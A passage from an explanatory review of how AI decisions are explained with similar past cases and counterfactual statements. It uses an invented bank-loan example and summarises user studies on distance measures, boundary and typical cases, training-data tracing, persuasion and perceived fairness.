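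*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports a similar pattern from four experiments with 731 people, which covered drinking and driving and a less familiar subject, chemical safety. People judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but the counterfactual explanations did not make people better at predicting the AI's decisions.

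Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than those about continuous quantities, such as weight. They suggest that "change your credit score from bad to good" may be easier to understand than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. The loan applicant would probably understand the statement about having no missed payments more easily than the one about the debt ratio, but it would be less useful as advice because nobody can undo a missed payment.

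Drinking more does raise blood alcohol, so people in the drinking experiments who took the app's factors for real causes were mostly right. Those experiments therefore could not reveal the harm that Tešić and Hahn found. In the salary experiments, a statement could be true of the AI and still be bad advice for Tom, because renting a penthouse would have changed the prediction but not his pay. Counterfactual statements can therefore correct a misreading about what would change the decision while encouraging one about what would change the outcome in the world. A bank that uses them could word them strictly in terms of its own decision and add the kind of warning that Tešić and Hahn tested.

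### Showing how factors are connected

Neither a warning nor a statement about one factor shows how factors work together, but a program could display this. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that starts with cases similar in one factor and lets the user add more factors to see how they combine. All the participants in its user study had a lot of experience with machine learning and knew SHAP well. They quickly understood the view of a single factor, but some needed help once there were more, and they found the display of interaction effects hardest.

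Jin and colleagues likewise say that diagrams of several interacting factors are hard to interpret. If specialists struggle with them, most loan applicants probably will too. A sentence might work better than a diagram for a single important interaction. The bank could write that high debt counted for more because the applicant had also missed two payments, and that correcting either one would remove the extra penalty.

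If the list came with a causal graph, an arrow from years in job to missed payments would let a reader see why keeping a steady job can help an applicant more than its 2-point contribution suggests. But if the bank drew the arrow in the wrong direction, the graph would make a mistaken causal explanation look more authoritative than the list alone would.

Practice with feedback could help people notice that they have misunderstood, whatever the display. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the participants who worked with a researcher and 69% of those who worked alone agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. But the procedure took an average of 38 minutes with a researcher and 29 minutes alone. That may be reasonable for a loan officer who will use a system every day, but not for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused one loan.

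## How similar cases are chosen

If the bank explains its refusal with past cases instead of factors, it has to decide which cases count as similar. Most systems show the k nearest neighbours, the records at the smallest calculated distance from the new case. A common formula for the distance is

d(a, b) = √[ Σ wᵢ × ((aᵢ − bᵢ) / sᵢ)² ]

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two cases' values for factor i. The scale sᵢ makes factors with different units comparable, and the weight wᵢ sets how much each factor counts. If every scale and weight is 1, the result is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points.

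### Scales and weights

The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 40%, 2 missed payments and 6 years in the job, written as (40, 2, 6). Two past borrowers are P, at (41, 5, 6), and Q, at (46, 2, 6). In raw units P is nearer, with a distance of √(1² + 3²) = 3.2 against 6 for Q. But in raw units, one missed payment counts only as much as one percentage point of debt ratio. If the bank divides each difference by the factor's standard deviation, which is 4 for the debt ratio and 1.5 for missed payments, Q is nearer, with a distance of 1.5 against √(0.25² + 2²) = 2.0 for P.

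Weights can reverse the order again. If the bank gives the debt ratio a weight of 2 and the other factors a weight of 1, the distances are 2.03 for P and 2.12 for Q. An applicant who sees only the chosen borrower can't tell that a different weight would have selected a different borrower.

Another way to scale a factor is to divide by its range. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006), a method for choosing explanatory cases, divides the difference between two cases on each numerical factor by the range of allowed values and subtracts the result from 1. It then takes a weighted average of the factors' scores. Suppose the bank's form accepts debt ratios from 0 to 100 and up to 10 missed payments. With equal weights on the three factors, Q scores 0.98 and P scores 0.90. If the form accepted up to 100 missed payments, P would score 0.987 and overtake Q, even though the borrowers had not changed.

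The simplest way to compare categories is to score a match as 1 and anything else as 0. When categories have an order, closer ones can score as partly similar. For a person's last meal, ranked as none, snack, lunch or full meal, Cummins and Bridge suggest scoring "none" and "snack" as two-thirds similar and "none" and "lunch" as one-third similar.

No single distance formula suits every task. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes a tool that finds past cases resembling a suspicious one and plots them as coloured points, with shorter distances for more similar cases. The tool can use one formula to find the cases and another to place them on the plot, so its designers tested different combinations. If the two formulas differ, a case can be among the nearest neighbours and still appear far away on the plot.

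### What happens when a filter gets tighter

A search for nearest neighbours always returns the k closest cases, even if none of them is close. A hard filter keeps every case within set limits, which may be hundreds of cases or none. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bank has records of 1,000 past applicants who got loans, and it adds one condition at a time to find people like the refused applicant.

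| Filter | Cases left | Defaults | Default rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 18–23% |
| Debt ratio from 36 to 44 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 22–40% |
| Also two missed payments | 20 | 9 | 45% | 26–66% |
| Also five to seven years in the job | 4 | 1 | 25% | 5–70% |

The intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, show which underlying default rates are reasonably compatible with each count. The first two conditions raise the rate from 20% to 45%, which makes sense for an applicant with high debts and missed payments. The third appears to cut the rate almost by half, but the lower rate is based on only four borrowers. One more default among them would have made it 50%, and its actual interval of 5–70% includes every other rate in the table.

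Tightening the filter selects people who resemble the applicant more closely, but it can leave so few of them that the rate becomes very uncertain. The bank could make this uncertainty clearer by showing the count next to the rate, since "1 of 4" looks less reliable than "25%". A user who can adjust the filter could also keep changing it until it gives a rate they like.

The bank knows whether people defaulted only if it lent to them, and filtering the archive cannot correct for this. Borrowers whose records resemble this applicant's may have had something else in their favour, or may have applied when the bank was less strict, so their default rate could understate or overstate the applicant's risk.

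### What looks similar to a model and to a person

Two cases can have very different data and still get the same score from a model. In the loan formula, someone with a debt ratio of 52, no missed payments and six years in the job gets the same score as the applicant, because the higher debt ratio adds 6 points and the clean payment record subtracts 6. A search for similar scores would return this person as a perfect match, although their scaled distance from the applicant is 3.3, more than twice Q's. The applicant might reasonably object that someone who has never missed a payment is not in the same position.

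Neural networks raise the same problem, but it is harder to see. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before producing an answer. Many systems choose similar cases by measuring the distance between these lists, because the lists reflect what the network uses to decide. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested whether cases chosen this way also look similar to people.

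They trained one network to tell butterflies from moths and another to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Both were over 97% accurate. The researchers also paid 180 people to judge which of two images looked more like a third, and collected 6,000 of these judgements. They then trained new versions of the networks on both the correct labels and the human judgements. For each judgement, training added the penalty

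max[ d(reference, closer image) − d(reference, farther image) + 1, 0 ]

which disappears only when the image that people found closer is also closer in the network's representation, by at least 1. The penalty and the classification error had equal weight.

New participants then classified images. For each image, they saw one labelled example from each class but not the network's prediction. The participants who judged X-rays had no medical training.

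| How the examples were chosen | Correct, butterfly or moth | Correct, pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in the ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in the network trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary network's neighbours were worse than random examples for butterflies and moths, and no better than random for X-rays, so a network can be very accurate and still choose poor examples for people. It is less clear why the new networks helped so much. When people compared the two networks' neighbours from the correct class, they preferred the new network's only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths. For X-rays it was 52%, not significantly different from an even split.

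Liu and colleagues object to leaving the first network alone and choosing examples with a second one that only imitates human judgements. This would be easier, but they argue that the examples would look convincing without reflecting how the first network made its prediction, so they would persuade people instead of justifying the answer. They also tried pairing the nearest example from the predicted class with the farthest one from the other class. Accuracy rose to 97.8% for butterflies and moths and 90.0% for X-rays, but they advise against using this pairing in practice because it pushes people towards the prediction and would probably cause overreliance.

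### Cases nearer the boundary

A less similar case can be more convincing than the closest one. Suppose the most similar person the bank has refused had a debt ratio of 42 and was otherwise identical to the applicant. The applicant can reply that this person had more debt. A refused person with a debt ratio of 36 is a harder example to dismiss, because they had less debt than the applicant and still didn't get a loan.

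*Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case Based Reasoning* (2005), a doctoral thesis, calls this an a fortiori argument: what was true of a weaker case should be even more true of a stronger one. Such cases lie between the new case and the decision boundary, where the system's answer changes (for the bank, at a score of 34). Cummins and Bridge report an earlier test by Dónal Doyle and colleagues in which an expert preferred the boundary case to the nearest neighbour eight times out of nine, the exception being a neighbour identical to the new case.

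Doyle's method needed someone to specify, for each factor and each outcome, which differences made a case a better explanation. KLEOR avoids this by using the distances the system already has. The simplest version finds the most similar case with the opposite outcome and checks that it really is across the boundary. Then, from the cases with the same outcome as the new one, it shows the one most similar to the case across the boundary. For the refused applicant, it would find the most similar person who got a loan, and then the refused person who most resembled that borrower. Stricter versions also require the chosen case to lie between the new case and the one across the boundary, either overall or on as many factors as possible.

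Cummins and Bridge tested KLEOR on records of 127 people who had taken a breath test in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005. Thirty staff and students compared pairs of cases that supported a correct verdict of over or under the limit, and chose the more convincing. Twenty-seven preferred the cases chosen by the simplest version of KLEOR, two preferred those chosen by Doyle's method, and one was undecided. Sixteen of the 30 had already heard of boundary cases, but the other 14 had similar preferences.

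The experiment did not compare boundary cases with ordinary nearest neighbours, so it can't show that boundary cases are better. It also used only correct verdicts, and a boundary case might make a wrong verdict equally convincing. This is a particular risk because, as Cummins and Bridge point out, records near the boundary are more likely to contain errors. If the bank had wrongly recorded a sound applicant as refused, KLEOR could pick that very record.

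An emergency department in California tried boundary cases on a harder problem, whether to admit young children with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The system predicted whether each child needed admission, showed a past patient in support, and added text comparing the two patients. In one example, it recommended admission and cited an older child who had responded better to treatment but was still admitted. Walsh and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, concluded that these explanations made the system more useful to clinicians.

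*Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, a later analysis by Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), casts doubt on that conclusion. Two specialists and the clinicians who treated 109 of the children rated the system's output. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.49 and 0.56 on whether the predicted decision was right. On whether the past patient was a useful explanation, it was 0.36 between the clinicians and one specialist, −0.02 between the clinicians and the other, and −0.01 between the two specialists. A designer who asked only one of these specialists which cases to show could have built a system whose explanations the other raters did not find useful.

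### Typical cases for spotting mistakes

Boundary cases are meant to support a prediction. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) instead wanted cases that would help people notice when a prediction was wrong. Their examples are handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. If a network mistakes an untidy 4 for another digit, the nearest neighbours from the wrong class may be untidy too, which would make the mistake look reasonable. Neat, typical examples of the wrong digit would make the mismatch easier to see.

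The method first finds the patches of a digit that most affect the network's prediction. It does this by running LIME on 1,000 training images of each digit and keeping the patches that recur. It then uses SAGE, a global importance score, to drop patches with little effect across the whole class. It sorts the remaining patches into seven groups by shape, keeps the best patch from each group, and removes any that largely overlap. It also builds a prototype of each digit by giving every pixel its median value across the training images.

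When the network classifies a new image, the program scores candidate images from the predicted class with

L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where N is the candidate, P is the prototype and ρ is a constant, set to 1. Mᵢ is a mask that keeps only the pixels in patch i, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. L is therefore the squared difference between candidate and prototype, counted only in the parts that matter. The program shows the three candidates with the lowest L.

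The new image doesn't appear in this formula. It affects the choice only by determining the predicted class and, if the program starts from a pool of neighbours, the candidates in it. The chosen examples are therefore better described as typical cases than as similar ones. In a check on 100 images, they were farther from the new image than ordinary nearest neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 compared with 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 compared with 5.55).

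Ford and Keane showed 98 English speakers 36 digits, half of which the network had misclassified. Each digit came with three examples, chosen by the new method for one group and by nearest neighbours for the other. Participants rated the correctness of the network's answers from 1 to 5. The first group gave wrong answers lower ratings than the second group did (2.49 compared with 2.83) and gave right answers about the same ratings (4.33 and 4.35). The first group judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% for the second, and took 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. The groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples or how much they trusted the system.

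The improvement is modest, and it was measured on clean, centred images in a test where the network was wrong half the time. The approach looks for cases near the centre of a class, whereas KLEOR looks for cases near the edge. Either can be sensible, depending on the purpose. Typical defaulters might help a loan officer see that an applicant doesn't belong with them, but they would tell the applicant less about how the bank treated people in a similar position.

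### Adjusting cases for their differences

Even a well-chosen case usually differs from the new one, and readers have to allow for the difference themselves. Property valuers routinely do this by adjusting the prices of similar homes, called comparables, for differences such as size and condition. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turned this practice into an explanation method.

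In an example from their interface, a comparable house has a price of $600,000. The program changes one attribute at a time until the comparable matches the house in question. Reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowers the price by $76,800. Improving the condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and moving the house from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the city centre adds $44,800. Together, these changes bring the price to about $570,700. The price of a second comparable is adjusted from $710,000 to $662,300. Averaging the two adjusted prices, with more weight on the more similar house, gives an estimate of $620,200.

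Readers can check these steps. The last one is suspicious, because moving a house 80 metres closer to the centre should not add as much as $44,800 to its price. The display also shows that the AI predicted a price of only $504,600 for the house and had undervalued the two comparables by 7.6% and 11.3%. A reader could reasonably conclude that the AI's prediction for this house is also too low.

For a formula like the bank's, the adjustment is simple. P's risk score is 49.5, and lowering P's debt ratio by one point subtracts 0.5 while removing three missed payments subtracts 9, which gives the applicant's score of 40. In more complicated models, the effect of a change depends on where it starts, so Zhang and colleagues trace a path of short straight segments from the comparable to the new case. They fit the path to the model's predictions, with penalties for changing many attributes in one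 step, changing the same attribute twice, reversing direction, and taking steps of very uneven value. The penalties are meant to make the path easier to read, but they also make it follow the model less closely.

The researchers tested the method with 330 people, who estimated house prices or salaries from one to four comparables. One group saw plain comparables, and another also saw a linear formula fitted to them. A third saw each comparable adjusted with a simple linear approximation, and a fourth saw the traced adjustments. Participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. The group that saw traced adjustments gave narrower ranges, with midpoints closer to the truth, than the other three groups, which did not differ from each other. Two comparables worked better than one, but people made larger errors with four than with three.

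However, the traced adjustments also produced the most accurate estimates in tests without any people. Participants could therefore have improved by copying the estimate on the screen, so their improvement doesn't show that they understood the model better. Some of the 25 students in an earlier study found the detailed steps overwhelming. One of the five property professionals the team interviewed objected that the houses between the comparable and the house in question don't exist and have no market price. The method also assumes that someone has already chosen the comparables, and its estimates got worse as these became less similar to the house in question.

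### Similar patients

Choosing the cases is especially hard in medicine, where two patients can be alike in one respect and very different in another. Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, asked three cancer specialists in the Czech Republic what they compare when making decisions about patients. They settled on ten categories: age, family history, medical history, social history, medication, allergies, type of tumour, treatment (the overall strategy, such as palliative care), treatment type (the method, such as surgery or chemotherapy) and side effects.

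The team had about 150,000 records of 4,267 breast cancer patients. For each category, its program picked out the relevant passages in a patient's notes, turned them into lists of numbers and compared these between patients. To test the results, the three specialists rated how similar five other patients were to each of ten patients in every category. The researchers compared the program's rankings with the specialists' using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

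One of the best versions of the program averaged 0.31. It reached 0.62 for treatment type and for family history, and 0.47 for treatment, but the researchers describe the results for six of the ten categories as mostly random. Age was one of the six, because the notes didn't state it. The specialists agreed little with one another about social history, allergies and side effects, so these categories had no reliable standard to match. A single overall score would have hidden these differences, and a doctor might have assumed that a patient with a similar treatment was similar in every way.

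Some newer systems still use a single score. *MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for doctors that searches 36,000 cases by both keywords and similarity of meaning. It highlights the details most relevant to the doctor's query in yellow or red. Half the cases come from real intensive care records and half from a simulator, so a "similar patient" may never have existed, which is a serious problem if the doctor wants to know what happened to real people.

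Giving one language model the cases of similar patients raised its accuracy from 86.8% to 91.4% on one set of clinical exam questions and from 84.6% to 85.1% on another. The researchers did not test whether the cases also helped doctors, and they note that no standard dataset exists for judging whether a system has found the right patients.

### Tracing a chatbot's words to its training text

Language models have no archive of past decisions, but a program can search their training text for passages that resemble an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents in a few seconds.

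The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, and keeps those least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. It keeps at most 5 matches for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens gets at most 23. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the whole answer, and marks the most relevant ones with the strongest colour. In one example, a user could click on a sentence about the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, and read a web page in the training data that contained the same words.

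Exact matching can miss the true source after small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with changed variable names. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the changed names broke the match into fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

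The OLMoTrace paper evaluated how relevant the matches were but did not test what users understood from them. One expert rated the relevance of the top five documents in 98 conversations, and the language model GPT-4o then judged relevance while the researchers improved the settings. With the final settings, GPT-4o rated 63% of the top documents as relevant. The paper also warns that a matching document should not be read as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. Methods exist to estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but they take too much computation for data on this scale.

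## What readers take from similar cases

Readers have to draw their own conclusion from a similar case. Suppose the bank shows the refused applicant only the past borrower who repaid in full. That borrower had a debt ratio of 39 instead of 40 and one missed payment instead of two. To learn from this, the applicant has to judge whether the borrower is similar in the ways that matter, note the outcome, and decide whether to expect the same outcome in their own case.

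Readers can be wrong about all of this. The two records look almost identical, but one missed payment is worth 3 points in the bank's formula. The outcome is also ambiguous. The borrower repaid, but the formula gives that record a score of 36.5, above the bank's limit of 34, so the bank would now refuse the loan. The screen could show the same borrower as "repaid" or "refused", depending on whether the bank displays what happened or its model's decision. Even when the likeness and the outcome are clear, one person's repayment is weak evidence that another will repay.

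### Judging whether a case is alike

In the interviews for the *EUCA* framework, Jin and colleagues found that participants understood the idea of a similar case intuitively, and one compared it to the way humans make decisions. Comparing the cases was harder. One participant did not want to read through other people's health records, and another asked for a table with the important factors highlighted. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends showing similar examples but says a common pitfall is to use similarity criteria that mean nothing to users.

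Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, tested whether helping people compare the cases changes how they rate an explanation. Their 89 participants, most of them with a background in science or technology, saw 12 predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the drink-driving limit. The system supported each prediction with the most similar case from a set of 85. It showed this case alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with a comparison in sentences, or next to the most similar case with the opposite outcome. Participants saw each format three times. They rated from 1 to 5 how good the explanation was for assessing the system's decision-making, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

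Neither the table nor the sentences got significantly higher ratings than the case alone. Gates and colleagues suggest that people are comfortable judging similarity for themselves in an everyday subject like drinking. Some participants had also followed the search for the case by answering the system's questions one at a time, but this made no difference to their ratings.

People find it much harder to judge a classification for themselves when the material is unfamiliar. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 native English speakers a network's classifications of handwritten digits, half of them ordinary numerals and half Kannada, as in the pair's later study of typical cases. Each classification came with three nearest neighbours, and the network got 9 of the 21 wrong for each script. With ordinary numerals, participants recognised almost all the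 right answers as right and 77% of the wrong ones as wrong. With Kannada, they still recognised 90% of the right answers but only 43% of the wrong ones.

Their ratings barely reflected this difficulty. On average, they rated the examples' helpfulness at 3.71 out of 5 for the network's mistakes in Kannada and 3.49 for its mistakes in ordinary numerals. They spent about 15.4 seconds on each mistake in both scripts. Because everyone saw examples, the experiment shows how much familiarity matters but not whether the examples helped. To judge an untidy digit, a reader needs to know how far a digit can vary before it becomes a different one, and a reader can't learn that from three examples. An applicant who has never seen anyone else's file lacks the similar knowledge that a loan officer has from reading thousands.

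### When the outcomes disagree

Jin and colleagues' participants were easily confused when similar examples had different outcomes. One complained that the examples for a bird "could be this or this or this". The researchers suggest that showing typical cases might solve the problem, because typical cases of different outcomes are easier to tell apart. But most participants mistook typical cases for similar ones, and only a few realised that a typical case represents an average.

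Mixed outcomes can also be the most useful information on the screen. If two of the applicant's nearest neighbours defaulted and one repaid, past cases don't settle whether the applicant will repay, and the applicant has good reason to want to know that. One *EUCA* participant planned to use mixed outcomes to judge the AI when its answer was unexpected. If the participant's own answer appeared among the similar examples, the participant thought the AI might only need some improvement, but if it didn't, the AI might be completely unreliable.

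People tend to give lower ratings to explanations that show such disagreement. In Gates and colleagues' experiment, the pair of cases with opposite outcomes got the lowest ratings. It scored about 0.4 points below the case with a comparison table for goodness and for convincingness, and about 0.3 below it for trust. When the researchers allowed for how similar the case was and whether the prediction was right, the pair scored significantly below all three other formats on every rating. However, about half of the predictions were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants which. Lower trust was a reasonable response to such a system, and the ratings don't show whether the pair misled people or warned them. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Dónal Doyle's team, in which a case with the opposite outcome had little effect overall but was useful to people who thought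 the recommendation was wrong.

A system could show a case with the opposite outcome only when there is reason for doubt. *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) evaluated explanations of this kind with 12 people. According to *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* (Gates and Leake), the system showed a past case, a text about how it differed from the new one, and a confidence value. It added the opposing case only if the confidence value fell below a threshold.

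People also preferred agreeable examples in QuickDraw, an online game in which users draw an object and a program tries to recognise it. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed 1,150 users examples from the program's training data. "Normative" explanations showed other people's drawings of the object the user had meant to draw, while "comparative" ones showed similar-looking drawings of other objects. When the program failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative explanations felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve opinions of the program. The researchers suggest that these explanations sometimes exposed its limitations and may have surprised people. If so, the less popular explanations gave users accurate information about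 the program. The higher ratings reflect how people felt, and don't show that anyone could predict what the program would recognise next.

### How cases persuade

A case that agrees with the prediction can be very convincing. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) reports what Gates and Leake believe was the first experiment on past cases as explanations. Thirty-seven people judged how convincing predictions of blood alcohol levels were when they came with a past case, a rule, or no explanation. Cases scored significantly better than rules. But a convincing explanation is an advantage only when the prediction is right, and the experiment did not measure whether cases helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

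Similar cases affect readers partly through emotion. One of Jin and colleagues' participants had felt safe from diabetes at 33. Reading about a similar person who developed the disease "kind of got me in the gut", whereas figures about the AI's performance appealed to the participant's brain. The case was a mock-up, so it was not evidence about the participant's own risk.

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested what happens when similar cases support a wrong answer. Across two experiments, a total of 349 people rated from 1 to 5 whether a network had classified handwritten numerals correctly. Half of the conditions showed the three nearest neighbours from the training data. The others showed three unrelated numerals, so that the screens looked alike in every condition.

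The neighbours made no significant difference to ratings of right answers. For wrong answers, they raised the average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. People still recognised the mistakes as mistakes but judged them less harshly, apparently because the neighbours made them easier to understand. In one example, the network classified a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours shown were 0s that looked like 6s.

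Participants also became more lenient towards individual mistakes as they saw more of them. In the first experiment, wrong answers got an average rating of 1.23 when 3% of the answers were wrong, 1.93 when 30% were wrong and 1.99 when 60% were wrong. Trust in the whole system, by contrast, was highest at 3%. Seeing the neighbours made participants more lenient towards single errors but had no significant effect on their trust in the network.

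These participants had read numerals since childhood and could overrule the examples. People who can't recognise a mistake on their own have less protection, and the Kannada results suggest that they miss more than half of the mistakes even when shown neighbours. It is unclear whether the neighbours make this worse, because that experiment had no group without them.

### Mistaking cases for a rate or a method

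Three similar cases are far too few to estimate a default rate, even if the bank chooses them without looking at their outcomes. A reader who sees that two of three borrowers defaulted may infer a rate of 67%. In the bank's invented archive, the rate was 45% among the 20 borrowers with similar debts and two missed payments. Three people picked at random from a large group with that rate would include at least two defaulters 43% of the time and none 17% of the time.

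If the bank chooses cases because they support its decision, applicants learn even less from the screen. Suppose it shows three defaulters. If the bank had chosen cases at random, this result would be eight times as likely at a true default rate of 90% as at 45%, because (0.9 ÷ 0.45)³ = 8, so it would be some evidence of a high rate. But if the bank shows only defaulters, the screen will look the same at either rate. Nine of the 20 similar borrowers defaulted, which is enough to fill three such screens, even though the other eleven repaid. An applicant who doesn't know how the bank chose the cases can't tell how strong the evidence is.

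Readers may also wrongly think that the system reached its decision by comparing these cases, because a list of comparable people looks like a record of how someone reached a decision. The loan formula doesn't compare applicants with past borrowers when it scores them, so the applicant's score would still be 40 even if all three borrowers on the screen had repaid. Jin and colleagues noticed that similar examples reveal little about how a system decides, so participants made up a process as they compared the cases.

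### Why people judged these explanations less fair

What readers believe about the method can affect whether they think a decision is fair. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people about fictional decisions that had gone against someone. In one, a car insurer denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest price. In the case-based version, Sarah learns that the decision drew on thousands of similar cases and reads about one of them, Claire, who was slightly older, drove slightly more, and had an accident the following year. Other versions listed the influence of each factor, showed what would have changed the decision, or gave statistics for people in the same demographic groups.

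Some of the 19 people interviewed objected to the comparison itself. One participant pointed out that other things could have influenced an earlier employee's poor performance, so it did not mean the person now seeking promotion would perform badly. The same participant assumed elsewhere that the system must have used more cases than the one it showed.

The researchers then ran two online experiments in which participants rated how appropriate the factors were, how fair the process was and how deserved the outcome was. In one experiment, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which gave a different kind of explanation. Participants rated the factors as less appropriate and the process as less fair when the explanation was a similar case. For loans, they also rated the outcome as less deserved. These differences appeared consistently when similar cases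 were compared with statements of what would have changed the decision, but only occasionally when they were compared with the other two kinds of explanation.

In the other experiment, 325 people each saw one kind of explanation or none, and differences between the stories obscured any effect of the explanations. Real applicants usually get a single explanation, so this experiment, which found little effect, is closer to their situation.

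*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) used a real model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each of 160 participants saw one of the same four kinds of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. The case-based explanation usually gave the share of people in the training data identical to the defendant who had the predicted outcome, or described the nearest neighbour if nobody was identical. Participants rated predictions explained this way as less fair than those explained by lists of factor influence (p = 0.06) or demographic statistics (p = 0.08). Neither difference reached the usual threshold of 0.05, and the analysis also took account of participants' earlier views on machine learning and on the use of race. Dodge and colleagues nevertheless took this as evidence that people see case-based explanations as generally less fair.

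The participants' comments help to explain the low ratings. One thought a prediction unfair because the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. The explanation suggested this comparison, but the model did not make it. The model predicted reoffending using logistic regression, a formula whose weights came from 4,222 records.

Some of the suspicion was justified, however, because changing only the race of certain defendants would have changed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than others, and the gap was somewhat larger with case-based explanations than with lists of factor influence (p = 0.07). The model trained on the original data was only 52% confident on average about these defendants, and case-based explanations made this visible by showing a nearly even split among identical people.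 A lower fairness rating can therefore mean that an explanation helped readers notice a real problem with a prediction.

No replication of either comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for the general claim is still one effect found when people compared explanations side by side and another that fell just short of significance. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that people judge fairness mainly against their own understanding of how a system works. This would fit the complaint about the 22 individuals, but the two earlier experiments did not test it.

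### Dodge's case against showing cases

Jonathan Dodge, who led the study of reoffending predictions, later conjectured in *Position* (2022) that it is a bad idea to deploy case-based explanations unless the system itself uses nearest neighbours or something similar. With any other system, such as the loan formula, the explanation is unsound because it implies a method that the system doesn't use.

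Choosing the cases more carefully answers part of this objection. Ford, Kenny and Keane calculated how much weight their network gave to each part of an image and used those weights to search for neighbours, so the examples reflected the parts that most influenced its decision. The network still did not decide by comparing examples. LIME has a similar limitation, because the formula it fits only approximates the model it explains. Both kinds of explanation are unsound in this sense and should be labelled honestly.

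A system can also avoid the problem by using the neighbours as its output. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, by Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an interface for heart recordings that shows both individual neighbours and a summary of them, so readers don't have to guess the rate from a few cases. Readers can also edit the recording to see how the output changes.

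Dodge next argues that people dislike case-based explanations. The fairness studies support this only weakly. Ford and colleagues add that the 2019 study mostly summarised cases as percentages, whereas most studies show specific individuals. Participants in the blood alcohol experiments liked individual cases reasonably well. Dodge also cites an experiment in which both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance. This is a stronger reason for caution than dislike, but it also applies to rules. Another experiment, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), found that people made better decisions with examples than with explanations by factors.

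The third objection concerns distance. Two equally distant cases can differ in a way that decides the outcome or in a way that doesn't matter. For example, lowering the debt ratio by 4 takes 2 points off a risk score. This changes nothing for the refused applicant, who scores 40, but someone who scores 35 would get the loan. Distance also ignores anything missing from the records. Claire and Sarah look alike on paper, but one may be a much more reckless driver. Dodge accepts that missing information probably harms every kind of explanation, but argues that it harms case-based explanations more because the choice of cases depends entirely on distance.

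To show similar cases, the explainer also needs access to the training data and permission to show it. Access is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, at least for models with public training data, which OLMoTrace can search. Permission is still a problem for banks and hospitals. Removing a name may not hide who someone is if the record includes their gender, birth date and location. More detail makes a case easier to compare, but also easier to recognise.

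Dodge's most serious criticism is that a few examples are too weak to justify a strong claim, and sometimes contradict it. Dodge calls an explanation self-refuting when it contradicts the prediction. This happened in 16% of the test cases in the reoffending data, because fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome.

The best reply is that a judge ought to see this contradiction. If most people with the same record did not reoffend, the judge has a reason to reconsider the prediction, though with only a few such people the split could be due to chance. A similar case can be good evidence that a decision needs checking, even though it is poor proof that the decision is right. This defence works only if the system shows cases whose outcomes contradict its prediction. If the bank leaves out the borrowers who repaid, the applicant sees only a few examples that support the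 refusal, which is what Dodge objects to.

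## What happens when users control the ranking and the filters

A bank could give the applicant or the loan officer controls for choosing the factors and cases, instead of choosing them itself. Some controls change only what appears on the screen, while others change what the program calculates.

### Changing the display or the calculation

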